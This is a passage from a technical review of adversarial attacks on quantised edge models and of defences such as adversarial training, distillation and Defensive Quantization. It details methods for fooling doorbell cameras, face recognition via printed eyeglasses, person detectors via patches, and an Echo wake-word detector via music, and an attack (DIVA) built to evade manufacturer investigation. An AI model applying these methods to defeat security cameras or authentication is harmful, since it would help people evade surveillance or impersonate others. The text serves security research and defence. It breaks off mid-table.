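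Quantising to 8 bits gave almost no protection here. When the floating-point surrogate had the same architecture as the target, quantising the target to 8 bits lowered the attack success rate by about one percentage point. Using a surrogate with the other architecture lowered it by 10 to 17 points. A manufacturer trying to stop attacks from transferring therefore has more to gain from an architecture unfamiliar to attackers than from int8. Two-bit targets were harder to fool, but few attacks on them failed.

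Yang and colleagues also found that attacks made with a 2-bit surrogate often transferred better to the other architecture than those made with a floating-point one. Attacks made with a 2-bit ResNet-34 succeeded against the 8-bit ResNet-18 in 92.4% of cases, compared with 88.3% for the floating-point ResNet-34. They state that the 2-bit ResNet-18 also beats its floating-point version on every quantised ResNet-34, but their figures show it doing slightly worse at 8 bits, with 81.0% compared with 82.1%. For int8 devices, the 2-bit surrogate therefore had an advantage only when attacks transferred from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18.

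The Quantization Aware Attack (QAA) combines several bit widths in one surrogate. The attacker takes a trained network and fine-tunes it for one pass over the training data, so that the same weights work at different precisions:

$$\min_{w,\beta}\; \sum_q \sum_i L\big(f_q(x_i, w, \beta),\, y_i\big).$$

w stands for the weights and β for the scales and offsets used in rounding. The inner sum covers the training images x_i with labels y_i, and the outer sum covers the bit widths q. A change to the weights that helps at 32 bits but makes the answers much worse at 2 bits raises the total loss, so training favours weights that work at both.

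During the attack, the surrogate also switches between precisions. A perturbation that depends on one set of rounding thresholds will fail at another precision, so the attack has to find one that works at several. Training on every bit width would take a lot of computation, and Yang and colleagues found that layers that normalise activations work poorly when one network runs at very different precisions. The choice of bit widths is therefore a compromise.

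QAA is a way to train the surrogate for a gradient attack, and it needs no generator. In their abstract, Yang and colleagues report that QAA with a ResNet-34 surrogate on ImageNet beat the best earlier attack on quantised targets by 2.6 to 31.1 percentage points. Their introduction gives 2.6 to 11.8 points for what appears to be the same comparison. Both ranges start at 2.6 points, so the gain over an ordinary surrogate can be small.

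### Fooling the device but not the original

A manufacturer can more easily investigate an adversarial example if it fools the original model as well as the quantised one. For example, if a customer reports that a doorbell missed a visitor, an engineer can run the saved frame through the original model on a workstation, see the same mistake and start looking for an attack. DIVA is a gradient attack that aims to prevent this by fooling the adapted model on the device while the original still answers correctly.

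In simplified form, an attack of this kind looks for an altered image x′ within the budget that maximises

$$p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x') - c\, p_{\text{device}}(y \mid x'),$$

where y is the correct label, each p is the probability that one of the models gives it, and c sets the balance between the two aims. Suppose both models give "person" a probability of 0.95 for the unaltered frame. An ordinary attack might reduce both to 0.1. With c = 1, that has a value of 0, no better than the unaltered frame. A perturbation that leaves the original at 0.8 and reduces the device's model to 0.2 has a value of 0.6.

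DIVA uses the slight differences between the original and adapted models that make ordinary transfer less reliable. These differences may rarely matter on ordinary photographs, but the attack searches for images on which they do. Fooling only the adapted model is harder than fooling both, and the attack needs gradients from both models or from good surrogates for each. A manufacturer can make such an attack easier to notice by checking suspicious inputs on the exact file that the device runs, preferably on the same chip.

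### Patches and generators

A patch attack changes only a small area, such as a sticker, but can change the colours there by any amount. Rounding the pixels hardly affects a bold pattern. Huckelberry and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts a model could design stickers or printed clothing that fool every device running it. But they tested only faint changes spread over whole digital images, so their results don't show how well a patch transfers to an int8 model.

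Results for JSMA, an attack that changes the most influential values in an image, suggest that large local changes don't guarantee transfer. On Visual Wake Words, it changed only about 46 of the 27,648 colour values in each image, by about 31 levels on average. The floating-point network misclassified every altered image, but the int8 network still classified 49.4% correctly. JSMA stops once it has fooled the network it was computed on. A patch trained on many images would probably change each model's scores more and so transfer more reliably. This is an inference from how the attacks work.

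None of the measured results above come from a generator, so we are also inferring that generators can fool quantised models. The inference is fairly strong for untargeted attacks on int8 image classifiers. Generators such as LTP and NAT typically change many pixels by up to 10 or 16 levels, far more than rounding to whole levels can remove. They also fool networks with architectures they were not trained against, and in the ResNet experiments, changing the architecture reduced transfer much more than 8-bit rounding did.

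AdvGAN may be less reliable, because its images tend to lie near the boundary between two labels, as DeepFool's do. Training it with a larger κ should help, as a larger κ helped Carlini–Wagner examples transfer between bit widths. An attacker could also apply the idea behind QAA and train a generator against several precisions at once, using the straight-through estimator to pass gradients through the rounding.

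The effect of quantisation is harder to predict for targeted attacks and for audio. Costa and Pinto counted any wrong label as a success, as did Huckelberry and colleagues. A perturbation that still causes a mistake after rounding may no longer produce the label the attacker chose. All four studies used images. A loud perturbation from FAPG would probably survive int8 arithmetic better than the much quieter speaker-recognition attack at 57.2 dB. An int8 keyword spotter that uses MFCCs also rounds those values instead of the raw samples, so results for pixels may not carry over.

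## What has been shown on real devices, with cameras and microphones?

Quantisation is only one of the changes between an attacker's computer and a working product. The model also runs on a different chip, and the altered image or sound usually has to pass through a camera or microphone first. Researchers describe several kinds of experiment as attacks on real devices:

- A conversion test runs a quantised or otherwise converted model on an ordinary computer. The experiments by Bernhard and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues were of this kind.
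- A device test runs the model on the actual phone, board or microcontroller but feeds it image or sound files. Costa and Pinto did this, and so did Huckelberry and colleagues, who used a second microcontroller in place of the camera.
- A sensor test prints or plays the attack and records it with a camera or microphone. The model may run on a device, but many researchers classify the recordings on a workstation afterwards.

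The results for AdvGAN, FAPG and UAPG fit none of these descriptions, because the researchers fed files to unconverted models on a computer.

### Digital inputs on small boards

In *Enhancing TinyML Security*, Shah, Govindarajulu and colleagues (2024) tested adversarial examples made with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, on two devices. They ran an MNIST digit classifier on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a single-board computer with 1 GB of memory, and a classifier of three motion gestures on an ESP32, a microcontroller with 520 KB. They computed the examples on a workstation with white-box access to each network, so "transferability" in the paper's subtitle means moving examples between machines, not between independently trained models.

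The attack worked as well on the devices as on the workstation. With ε = 0.31, it caused errors on 67.9% of the digits on both the workstation and the Raspberry Pi. With ε = 0.9, it caused errors on 95.8% of the gestures on both the workstation and the ESP32. With ε = 0.1, the error rates on the devices were 24.5% for digits and 31.4% for gestures.

The study is small, with one attack and one simple task per device. Most of the gesture percentages match whole-number counts out of 118, so the test set probably contained about 118 recordings. Shah and colleagues call the perturbations imperceptible, but if pixels run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.31 can change each one by almost a third of its range. They don't say whether they quantised the models, but the gesture model's file takes up roughly two bytes per weight, which suggests it wasn't int8. Nearly identical weights should give nearly identical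 outputs on any chip, so the matching success rates mainly confirm that the conversion worked.

Canady, Zhou and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Edge-Based Object Detection for Assuredly Autonomous Systems*, found the same pattern with object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They used gradient attacks, with budgets of 8 to 32 levels, that made the detectors miss objects, mislabel them or report objects that weren't there. On a Jetson TX2, an NVIDIA module for embedded systems, the detectors' accuracy under attack closely matched that of the same models on a desktop computer. The Jetson was slower, with some models taking between 50 and 350 milliseconds per image, compared with between 10 and 80 on the desktop.

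The same paper shows how easily a simulated test can be confused with a physical one. It includes Poltergeist, a physical attack that aims sound at a camera's motion sensors to blur the picture. But Canady and colleagues describe adjusting the blur with three values, so they probably added it in software. The blur reduced the accuracy score of YOLOv3-tiny, a small detector, to zero in every variation. That suggests camera shake alone could disable this detector, but the detector was already weak, scoring only 20% to 25% on clean images.

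### What a sensor does to a perturbation

Printing and photographing an adversarial image changes the pixel values that the attacker designed. A printer can't reproduce every colour, and lighting changes the printed colours. Viewing the print from an angle distorts its shape, the lens blurs it, and compression discards fine detail. Suppose a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 levels from one pixel to the next, like a chessboard. If the camera is far enough away for each two-by-two block to land on one pixel of its sensor, the changes average to zero. A pattern made of larger blocks keeps most of its strength. This is why physical attacks usually use bold patterns in a small area instead of faint changes across the whole picture.

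A room changes sound in a similar way. The microphone picks up a perturbation directly and then as echoes off the walls. An echo that arrives five milliseconds late at half strength cancels half of a 100 Hz tone, because the delay is half of that tone's cycle, but it makes a 200 Hz tone 50% stronger. Loudspeakers also reproduce some pitches better than others, and background noise can cover quiet parts of the perturbation.

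Attackers can compensate by training over random transformations, a method called expectation over transformation. Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, credit it to a 2018 paper by Athalye and colleagues. Instead of maximising the model's loss on one exact input, the attacker maximises the average loss over many simulated recordings:

$$\max_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[L\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y\big)\big].$$

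Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or an echo, and 𝒯 is the range of conditions the attacker expects. In each training step, the program draws a transformation, applies it to the altered input and computes the loss. It then passes the gradient back through the transformation to the perturbation or to a generator's weights.

For example, two patterns might be meant to hide a visitor from the doorbell camera, which sends an alert when its "person" score passes 0.5. The first pattern gives a score of 0.05 when the visitor faces the camera in good light, 0.85 when the visitor turns slightly and 0.90 at dusk. The second gives 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Ordinary training would choose the first pattern, even though it works in only one of the three conditions, while training on the average would choose the second, which works in all three. However, training on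 the average only prepares a pattern for conditions included in the simulation, and covering a wider range usually requires a larger or more visible perturbation.

### A generator that designs eyeglasses

*A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019) combined these ideas with a true GAN. Its adversarial generative nets (AGNs) design eyeglass frames that make a face recognition model misidentify the wearer. The attacker has white-box access and wants to be identified either as anyone else (dodging) or as a chosen person (impersonation).

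An AGN has the same three networks as AdvGAN, but its generator receives 25 random numbers instead of a photograph and outputs a 64-by-176-pixel picture of eyeglass frames. The program pastes the frames over the attacker's face, and the target model classifies the result. The discriminator receives only the frames and compares them with real designs, so "realistic" means that they look like ordinary eyewear. The attack can change pixels by any amount, but only within the frames.

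To teach the discriminator what ordinary frames look like, Sharif and colleagues collected 26,520 images from web searches and kept 8,340 that showed only eyeglasses on a white background. They copied the colours and textures onto a single frame shape, because this made the frames easier to align with a face, and limited the colours to those their printer could produce. They then trained an ordinary GAN on these designs for 200 passes before beginning the attack.

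For impersonation, the generator then tries to maximise the target person's probability minus everyone else's:

$$p_t - \sum_{i \ne t} p_i = 2p_t - 1.$$

The two sides are equal because the probabilities add up to 1. To balance this aim against realism, the program computes one gradient for each, scales both to the length of the shorter one, and takes a weighted average:

$$d = \kappa\, d_{\text{real}} + (1-\kappa)\, d_{\text{fool}}, \qquad \kappa = 0.25.$$

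If the realism gradient has a length of 2 and the fooling gradient a length of 8, the fooling gradient is scaled down to 2 and then multiplied by three. Without the scaling, it would be twelve times as large as the realism gradient instead of three times. Training stops as soon as the attack works, or after one pass through the data, because longer training produced frames that no longer looked ordinary.

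Sharif and colleagues took three steps to make the frames work in front of a camera:

1. They trained the generator on many photographs of the same attacker, so that it couldn't rely on the details of one picture.
2. The attacker wore 3D-printed frames with green dots while moving their head. The dots showed the program how to tilt and stretch each generated design to fit the pose.
3. They measured how the printed colours changed under different lighting and applied the same changes during training.

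### How well the eyeglasses worked

The three attackers were members of the research team. Each tried both dodging and impersonation against four models. Two of the models used VGG, a network with about 268 million weights, and two used OpenFace, which has 3.7 million weights and was designed for phones and other small devices. For each network, one version recognised 10 people and the other 143.

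The researchers printed the best of 48 generated designs on glossy paper and attached it to the 3D-printed eyeglass frames. They filmed each attacker at a fixed distance in a windowless room, with a neutral expression and a moving head. Each attack produced an average of 75 video frames, which the models classified afterwards. The table shows the percentage of video frames that fooled each model, averaged over the three attackers. The same team's earlier attack optimises the colours of the eyeglasses directly, without a generator.

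| Model | Dodging, AGN | Dodging, earlier attack | Impersonation, AGN | Impersonation, earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 10 people | 98 | 66 | 96 | 54 |
| VGG, 143 people | 99 | 56 | 40 | 0 |
| OpenFace, 10 people | 94 | 67 | 64 | 37 |
| OpenFace, 143 people | 99 | 77 | 71 | 32 |

Overall, the AGN succeeded on 97% of frames for dodging and 68% for impersonation, compared with 67% and 31% for the earlier attack. The paper also gives the AGN's impersonation rate as 70%, but the twelve individual results average 68%. The two attacks had done about equally well on digital images, so the difference appeared only after printing and filming.

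Nearly all the gap in dodging comes from one of the three attackers. For him, the AGN succeeded on 95% of frames and the earlier attack on 9%. For the other two, the AGN succeeded on 99% and the earlier attack on 95%. With so few participants, the size of the AGN's advantage is uncertain.

The impersonation figures also overstate how well the attack works. When an attempt failed, the researchers picked another random target, and they needed 22 targets to get twelve results. If the ten abandoned targets count as zero, the average falls from 68% to 37%. One of the twelve results succeeded on only 3% of frames. In four of the twelve cases, no frames passed the model's high-confidence threshold, so a stricter system would have rejected those attempts. Dodging is therefore a much more dependable attack than impersonation.

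In a separate lighting test, the attackers kept their heads still while a lamp varied the light from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop. Dodging succeeded on 96% of frames and impersonation on 61%. Without the colour changes from step three, one attacker's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%. Turning or tilting the head mattered more than the light. Against VGG, each degree away from the camera cut the odds of success by about 6%, so ten degrees roughly halved them. None of these tests took place outdoors or at a distance typical of a surveillance camera.

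The attacks also transferred between the two kinds of network. Video frames that dodged VGG also dodged OpenFace in 44% to 52% of cases, while those that dodged OpenFace also dodged VGG in 20% to 28%. An attacker who can only get a large public model may therefore still have a fair chance against a compact one. However, harmless generated eyeglasses also fooled the OpenFace models 14% and 22% of the time in digital tests, so not all of that success comes from the attack.

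In another digital test, Sharif and colleagues looked for frames that many people could share. Generators trained on 100 people produced sets of ten designs, and at least one design in the set worked for 92% to 94% of other people. This would let an attacker make the eyeglasses once and hand them out, although the researchers didn't print these designs.

To test whether the eyeglasses looked suspicious, 301 people online labeled pictures of frames as real or computer-generated. They called real designs real 61% of the time, AGN designs 47% of the time, and designs from the earlier attack about a third of the time. The discriminator probably helped make the designs look real, but people could still somewhat tell the difference. Participants also saw only flat pictures of the patterns, and a person wearing glossy paper on plastic frames might attract more attention.

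### Patches from pretrained generators

A patch on clothing can hide a person from an object detector in much the same way. Early patches were garish, so Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, searched for natural-looking ones among the pictures that an existing GAN can make. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes the procedure. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a picture, and the program places the picture on a photograph and runs the detector to find people. It then uses the gradient to change the vector, while the generator's weights stay fixed. After many rounds, the picture lowers the detector's confidence but still resembles the GAN's training images.

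Like other searches of a GAN's latent space, this one is slower than AdvGAN, which needs only a single pass through its generator. The delay hardly matters when the attacker prints one patch and wears it every day.

Hu and colleagues tested their patches digitally and physically. According to the paper's *Supplemental Materials* (2021), they printed patches on paper and a cotton T-shirt and filmed them with a 720p webcam. They report in the abstract that people found the patches much more natural than earlier ones, while the attack's performance was "competitive". They don't claim that natural patches fool detectors more often. Filming with a webcam tests the patch through a real camera, but it doesn't show how the patch would perform against a camera that runs its own int8 detector.

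An attacker who sees only a detector's scores can search the same way without gradients. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, add random noise to the GAN's input vector z, make a patch from each noisy version, and measure how well it hides people. The update is

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(z - \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i\,\epsilon_i,\; -\tau,\; \tau\Big),$$

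where ε_i is the noise in version i, L_i is the resulting loss, n is the number of versions, σ sets the amount of noise and α the step size. Noise that raises the loss pushes z the other way. The vector has only 128 numbers, whereas a 256-by-256 colour patch has 196,608, so the search needs to explore far fewer directions. Lapid and colleagues report better results than other black-box attacks on five detectors, but these were digital tests.

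The limit τ makes the patch look natural by keeping z close to the kind of inputs the GAN was trained on, but it also rules out patches that might work better. In *DAP*, Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023) argue that this restriction makes it hard for GAN patches to be effective, inconspicuous and robust to real-world conditions all at once.

### Music that disables a voice assistant

In these sensor tests, only Li and colleagues attacked a model running on a consumer device. They composed guitar-like music that stopped an Amazon Echo from detecting its wake word, "Alexa". The wake-word detector is an easier target than the speech recogniser in Amazon's datacentres because it has to run on the speaker and Amazon updates it less often.

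The attack synthesises music with a fixed formula that imitates a plucked string, rather than with a generative network. PGD adjusts the pitch and volume of each note, and the resulting music is a universal perturbation.

Li and colleagues couldn't read the Echo's weights or scores, so they built a surrogate model from Amazon's published descriptions of its detector. They trained it on large speech collections and adapted it with 100 recordings of "Alexa" from ten people. They then optimised the music over simulated room echoes, with a penalty for sounds that the speech wouldn't mask. They report that the attack failed without the room simulation, but give no figures.

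In the physical test, a laptop played the music in a home while two people took turns saying the wake word. The paper's main result is that the Echo's F1 score fell from 92.5% to 11.0%. F1 combines the share of wake words that the Echo notices with the share of its responses that are correct. The reported 11% for correct responses would mean about eight false alarms for every correct response, but Li and colleagues say false alarms were uncommon. The share of wake words noticed is easier to interpret, and it fell from 92% to 10%.

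A larger set of trials varied the distance and volume. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 90 utterances to which the Echo still responded. The speakers' voices averaged 70 decibels.

| Volume of the music | Laptop 1.4 m from Echo | 1.9 m | 2.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 0 | 7 | 16 |
| 60 dBA | 0 | 11 | 19 |
| 50 dBA | 17 | 24 | 28 |
| 40 dBA | 37 | 39 | 43 |

Ordinary noise doesn't explain these failures, because at 70 decibels and 2.3 metres the Echo still responded to 96–99% of wake words over real guitar music, random notes or random tunes from the same synthesiser. Over the adversarial music, it responded to 16%.

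Music also avoids much of the timing problem that limits FAPG and UAPG. The Echo never responded when the music started one second before the wake word, but always responded when it started one second after. An attacker can play the music in a loop, and when it was looped, the Echo responded to four of 90 wake words.

The experiment involved one home and two speakers, and the simulated rooms used the same distances as the real tests. The researchers tried three sets of loudspeakers and reported the one that worked best. They didn't ask listeners whether the music seemed suspicious, and the music was as loud as the person speaking when it was most effective. The attack only blocks the wake word and doesn't make the Echo hear a command that nobody gave.

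### What a test of AdvGAN on a device would need

None of these experiments combines an AdvGAN-type generator with a model running on edge hardware. Sharif and colleagues used a generator and a camera, but classified the video on a computer. Li and colleagues attacked a real product without a generator. The two studies on small boards used gradient attacks and digital files.

AdvGAN is hard to use against a physical camera because it makes a new faint perturbation for each image, and someone standing in front of a doorbell can't add one to every frame the camera takes. A realistic test would either assume the attacker controls the link between the camera and the model, or train the generator to produce a patch or other object that works in many frames.

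If the attacker controls the link, the experimenter would need to time the generator on the hardware an attacker would use, including the time to copy each frame in and out. Speed doesn't matter for a printed object, but the generator has to be trained across changes in angle, distance and lighting.

Either version should test the same adversarial examples on the floating-point model, then on the converted file on a computer, and finally on the device, using the device's own camera if the attack is printed. A drop in the attack's success rate between two stages would show whether quantisation, the chip or the camera had weakened it. Comparing the generator with a gradient attack that has the same budget and is trained over the same conditions would show whether the generator was any better. A harmless pattern of the same size would show how many errors the device makes anyway.

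The test would also need enough people, places and separate recordings. Seventy-five frames from one video look much alike, so they provide far less evidence than 75 independent attempts. To apply the result to a whole product line, the experimenter would have to repeat the test on several units, because lenses and microphones vary even among units that run the same model.

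## How far does adversarial training protect a small model?

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. It doesn't change the number of weights or the calculations the finished network does, so the defence needs no extra memory or time on the device. But the network has to learn a harder task, and a small network may have too few weights to learn it.

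Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low on the training data. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after the worst change the budget allows to each input:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Mądry and colleagues made this the standard formulation, in which S is the set of allowed perturbations. The inner maximization is an attack on the current weights, and the outer minimization trains the weights to withstand it. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that researchers also use the term "adversarial training" for the contest inside a GAN, which is a different process.

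Suppose the doorbell's model can use either of two sets of weights. With the first, a visitor scores 0.92 on the ordinary frame and 0.08 after the worst perturbation. With the second, the scores are 0.80 and 0.60. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score. Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the ordinary frame, so it favors the first set, whose loss there is 0.08 rather than 0.22. Adversarial training minimizes the loss after the worst perturbation, which is 2.53 for the first set and 0.51 for the second. It therefore favors the second set, which raises the alert with or without the perturbation.

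### Three ways to estimate the worst change

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so each version of adversarial training puts a practical attack in its place.

The earliest version of adversarial training uses FGSM. Each training step needs two gradient computations, one to alter the images and one to update the weights, so training takes about twice as long as usual. But the network can learn to make FGSM's single step useless while remaining easy to fool. For example, the loss may bend so sharply around each image that its slope there points away from the perturbations that would work. Wiyatno and colleagues report that researchers thought this training withstood white-box attacks until others showed that it relied on gradient masking.

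PGD training takes several smaller steps, which makes this kind of evasion much harder. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, which requires eight gradient computations per update, so training that would otherwise take one hour takes roughly eight. Costa and Pinto still described PGD training as the state-of-the-art defence in 2024.

Ensemble adversarial training includes adversarial examples made for other networks. In the version Xiao and colleagues used, the network trains on clean images, FGSM examples made for its current weights, and FGSM examples made for two ordinary networks with different architectures. Distortions in the network's own gradients don't weaken this last group. These examples also add little computation during training, because the other networks never change and a developer can prepare the images in advance.

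### AdvGAN against defended networks

Xiao and colleagues trained their three MNIST and two CIFAR-10 architectures in all three ways and attacked them with AdvGAN. The table gives AdvGAN's success rate in per cent, followed in brackets by the better result of two gradient attacks, FGSM and Carlini–Wagner.

| Network | FGSM training | Ensemble training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 8.0 (4.6) | 6.3 (4.2) | 5.6 (4.4) |
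| MNIST, model B | 7.2 (6.0) | 5.8 (3.2) | 6.6 (9.0) |
| MNIST, model C | 18.7 (3.0) | 13.5 (2.2) | 12.6 (1.9) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 16.0 (13.1) | 14.3 (10.3) | 29.5 (22.8) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 14.3 (7.6) | 13.9 (8.4) | 20.8 (14.9) |

AdvGAN succeeded on 95% to 99% of images against the undefended versions. Against the defended versions, its success rate ranged from 5.6% to 18.7% on MNIST and from 13.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It still beat both gradient attacks in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Xiao and colleagues suggest this may be because its images look more like real ones, but they don't test that explanation.

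These rates come from a transfer test, so they are not a worst case. The researchers trained the generator against the ordinary network, then tested its images on the defended version. The PGD-trained network by Mądry and colleagues held up far better when the attack came from an ordinary copy than when PGD used the network's own weights. A generator trained directly against the defended CIFAR-10 networks would probably have fooled them much more often.

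The CIFAR-10 rows also seem to show that PGD training, the strongest of the three defences, gave the least protection. This may be because the wide PGD-trained network by Mądry and colleagues mislabels 12.7% of images even when they are unaltered. If Xiao and colleagues counted such mistakes as successful attacks, the gradient attacks' 14.9% success rate is barely above the network's normal error rate, and AdvGAN added about eight points. Their paper doesn't report the defended networks' error rates without an attack.

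Xiao and colleagues also tried a black-box version, in which the generator trained against a surrogate that learned from the target's outputs. On the defended ResNet, it succeeded in 12.5% to 24.3% of cases, slightly below the rates in the table. On MNIST model B, however, it succeeded in 10.3% to 12.2%, well above the 5.8% to 7.2% for the generator with access to the ordinary model's weights. An attacker with less information shouldn't normally do better. Perturbations made for the surrogate, which had model C's architecture, may have transferred better. The difference could also be due to chance, since the paper reports only one result per setting.

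### The MNIST challenge

Mądry and colleagues published a PGD-trained MNIST network and invited others to attack it. AdvGAN's black-box attack, its best-known result against a defence, came first, but the network kept 92.76% accuracy, so the attack fooled it on about 7% of digits. A generator with access to the network's weights left 88.93% accuracy, fooling it on about 11%. Readers often mistake the 92.76% for the attack's success rate because the abstract by Xiao and colleagues says that AdvGAN came first "with 92.76% accuracy".

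In the white-box tests by Xiao and colleagues, FGSM left the network with 95.2% accuracy, PGD with 93.7% and Carlini–Wagner with 91.7%. AdvGAN lowered accuracy further than all three. But black-box AdvGAN also beat white-box PGD, which had much better information, so the researchers may not have run PGD at full strength.

The white-box result is better evidence about the defence than anything in the table, because the generator could train against the defended network. It still failed on almost nine digits in ten, even with a budget of 0.3, which allows visible changes. MNIST is unusually easy to defend, though, because its digits are black and white, so a network can ignore moderate changes in brightness and lose little useful information. A camera that has to distinguish a visitor from a coat stand would lose information needed for the task if it ignored those changes.

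### Training on a generator's output

If a generator can attack a network, it can also supply the examples for adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN could speed up the process, but they don't test the idea. Training would alternate between the two sides:

1. The generator alters a batch of images, and its weights change to raise the classifier's loss on them.
2. The classifier trains on the altered images with their correct labels.

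Each round computes two gradients through the classifier, one to update the generator and one to update the classifier, compared with eight in seven-step PGD training. Running and updating the generator takes additional computation. If that is about equal to one more gradient through the classifier, the total is equivalent to three gradients instead of eight.

A small classifier may see no such gain. Merrigan and Smeaton's compact generator for face images had about two million weights, while a microcontroller's network may have 250,000. If computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, one pass through that generator takes about as much computation as eight passes through the classifier, and training with PGD takes less computation than training with the generator.

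A generator also gives a weaker estimate of the worst case. Write φ for its weights. As long as its output stays within the budget,

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+G_\phi(x), y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

On the right-hand side, the attacker chooses the best perturbation for each image separately, while on the left, one network has to produce the perturbations for every image. Training lowers the left side, but the right side can stay high. Suppose the generator initially causes an average loss of 3.0, when the worst case is 3.5. After training, the generator may cause a loss of only 0.4 while the worst case is still 3.2, because the classifier has learned to resist this generator and few other attacks.

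This kind of overfitting is likely, because generators tend to produce the same patterns repeatedly, such as the circular texture from LTP and BIA. A classifier that trains on such images can learn to ignore that texture. The extreme case of this repetition is the collapse seen in ordinary GANs. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, warn that GAN training also fails if one network gets far ahead of the other. It helps to update the generator along with the classifier, keep older generators, or mix in PGD examples, but each remedy reduces the time saved.

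Rob-GAN is one of two designs that combine GANs with adversarial training but work differently from this scheme. It trains an image generator, a discriminator that also classifies, and a gradient attacker together. The generator supplies new images to give the classifier more varied data, but the perturbations still come from gradients, so Rob-GAN doesn't avoid the computation PGD requires.

In GanDef, the classifier takes the generator's place, and a discriminator uses the classifier's raw scores to predict whether the input was clean or altered. The classifier learns to label both kinds of input correctly while preventing the discriminator from distinguishing them, which pushes it towards features that a perturbation doesn't disturb. Training still requires altered images from some attack, so the classifier's robustness depends partly on how strong that attack is.

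### Why small networks have more trouble

A network needs a more complicated boundary to classify every point within the budget correctly than to classify only the original images. For example, suppose each input has two values, class A contains the points (0, 0) and (4, 0), and class B contains (2, 1). A straight line at height 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each value by up to 0.8, the A points can rise to a height of 0.8 and the B point can drop to 0.2, so no straight line works. The squares of possible inputs around the three points still don't overlap, so a boundary that dips between the two A squares can separate the classes. A model that can only draw straight lines can't learn that boundary, however long it trains.

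Mądry and colleagues saw the same effect in real networks. Their smallest MNIST networks could learn ordinary digits but learned nothing useful when trained on PGD examples. Larger networks could handle both.

A network too small to learn both ordinary and adversarial inputs often loses accuracy on the ordinary ones. Costa and Pinto used PGD training on a microcontroller network that detects whether a picture contains a person. After conversion to int8, its accuracy on unaltered images was 78.5%, compared with 91.0% without the defence. A doorbell with those error rates would make more than 21 mistakes in every hundred pictures instead of nine, even if nobody attacked it. Costa and Pinto didn't train a larger network on the same pictures, so their result doesn't show how much of this loss comes from the network's size.

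Designers can use quantisation to give a model more capacity, because a chip can hold about four times as many int8 weights as floating-point ones. Computing with the extra weights still takes time and power.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Robust distillation tries to get more out of a small network by training it to copy a large one. A developer first gives a large teacher T adversarial training, then trains the small student S to match the teacher's answers even on altered images. One common form, Adversarially Robust Distillation, minimises in essence

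$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,H\big(S(x),\,y\big) + \alpha\,H\big(S(x+\delta),\,T(x)\big)\Big],$$

where H is the cross-entropy, α balances the two aims, and δ is a perturbation that a PGD-style attack finds for the student. The student has to give the altered image the answer that the teacher gives the clean one.

A small student can match the teacher's probabilities more easily than a label. Suppose the teacher gives a blurred picture of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog". Training on the label would require the student to output 1.0 for "cat" under every perturbation, which a small network may be unable to do. Matching 0.70 leaves more capacity for other pictures. Only the student goes on the device, so the teacher can be large. However, the developer has to adversarially train both networks, and the student can learn the teacher's mistakes.

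This method is easy to confuse with defensive distillation, the defence that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2016. In defensive distillation, the student learns smoother probabilities from the teacher, but neither network is trained on adversarial examples.

### Keeping perturbations from growing

Defensive Quantization, by Lin and colleagues, addresses quantisation shift. A tiny input perturbation can grow from layer to layer until it crosses several rounding thresholds, and rounding then enlarges it further. The method limits this growth while the network trains for low-precision arithmetic. Costa and Pinto describe it as keeping the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of output change to input change, below 1.

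If each of 20 layers can stretch a perturbation by a factor of 1.2, the whole network can stretch it by a factor of about 38. With a factor of 0.95 per layer, it shrinks to 36% of its original size. Defensive Quantization encourages this by adding a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_l \big\|W_l^{\top}W_l - I\big\|^2,$$

where W_l holds the weights of layer l, I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a layer preserves the length of whatever passes through it.

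A network with a constant of 1 can still misclassify perturbed images. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by eight levels produces a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.74. This can change the gap between two of the network's raw scores by up to 1.41 times as much, or 2.46, so only images on which the correct class leads by more than 2.46 are certain to keep their label. Limiting the constant also makes large leads harder to achieve, so a designer again trades accuracy against robustness.

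Costa and Pinto report that Lin and colleagues showed the method also works when combined with adversarial training, but they criticise the paper for not making clear which quantisation rules or devices it covers. A network for a graphics processor can be far larger than one for a microcontroller, so results from one may not carry over to the other.

### Defended int8 networks for microcontrollers

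Costa and Pinto tested four training defences on their three small networks. They couldn't train the int8 versions directly because the microcontroller format doesn't allow exact gradients, so they trained the floating-point networks with each defence and quantised them afterwards. For each defence, they chose the settings that worked best against PGD.

In the tests below, the attacker had the weights of the defended floating-point network, used them to make untargeted adversarial examples, and transferred those examples to the int8 version. None of the attacks used a generator. Each cell gives the int8 network's accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10, person detection (Visual Wake Words) and coffee plant diseases, in that order.

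| Training | No attack | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
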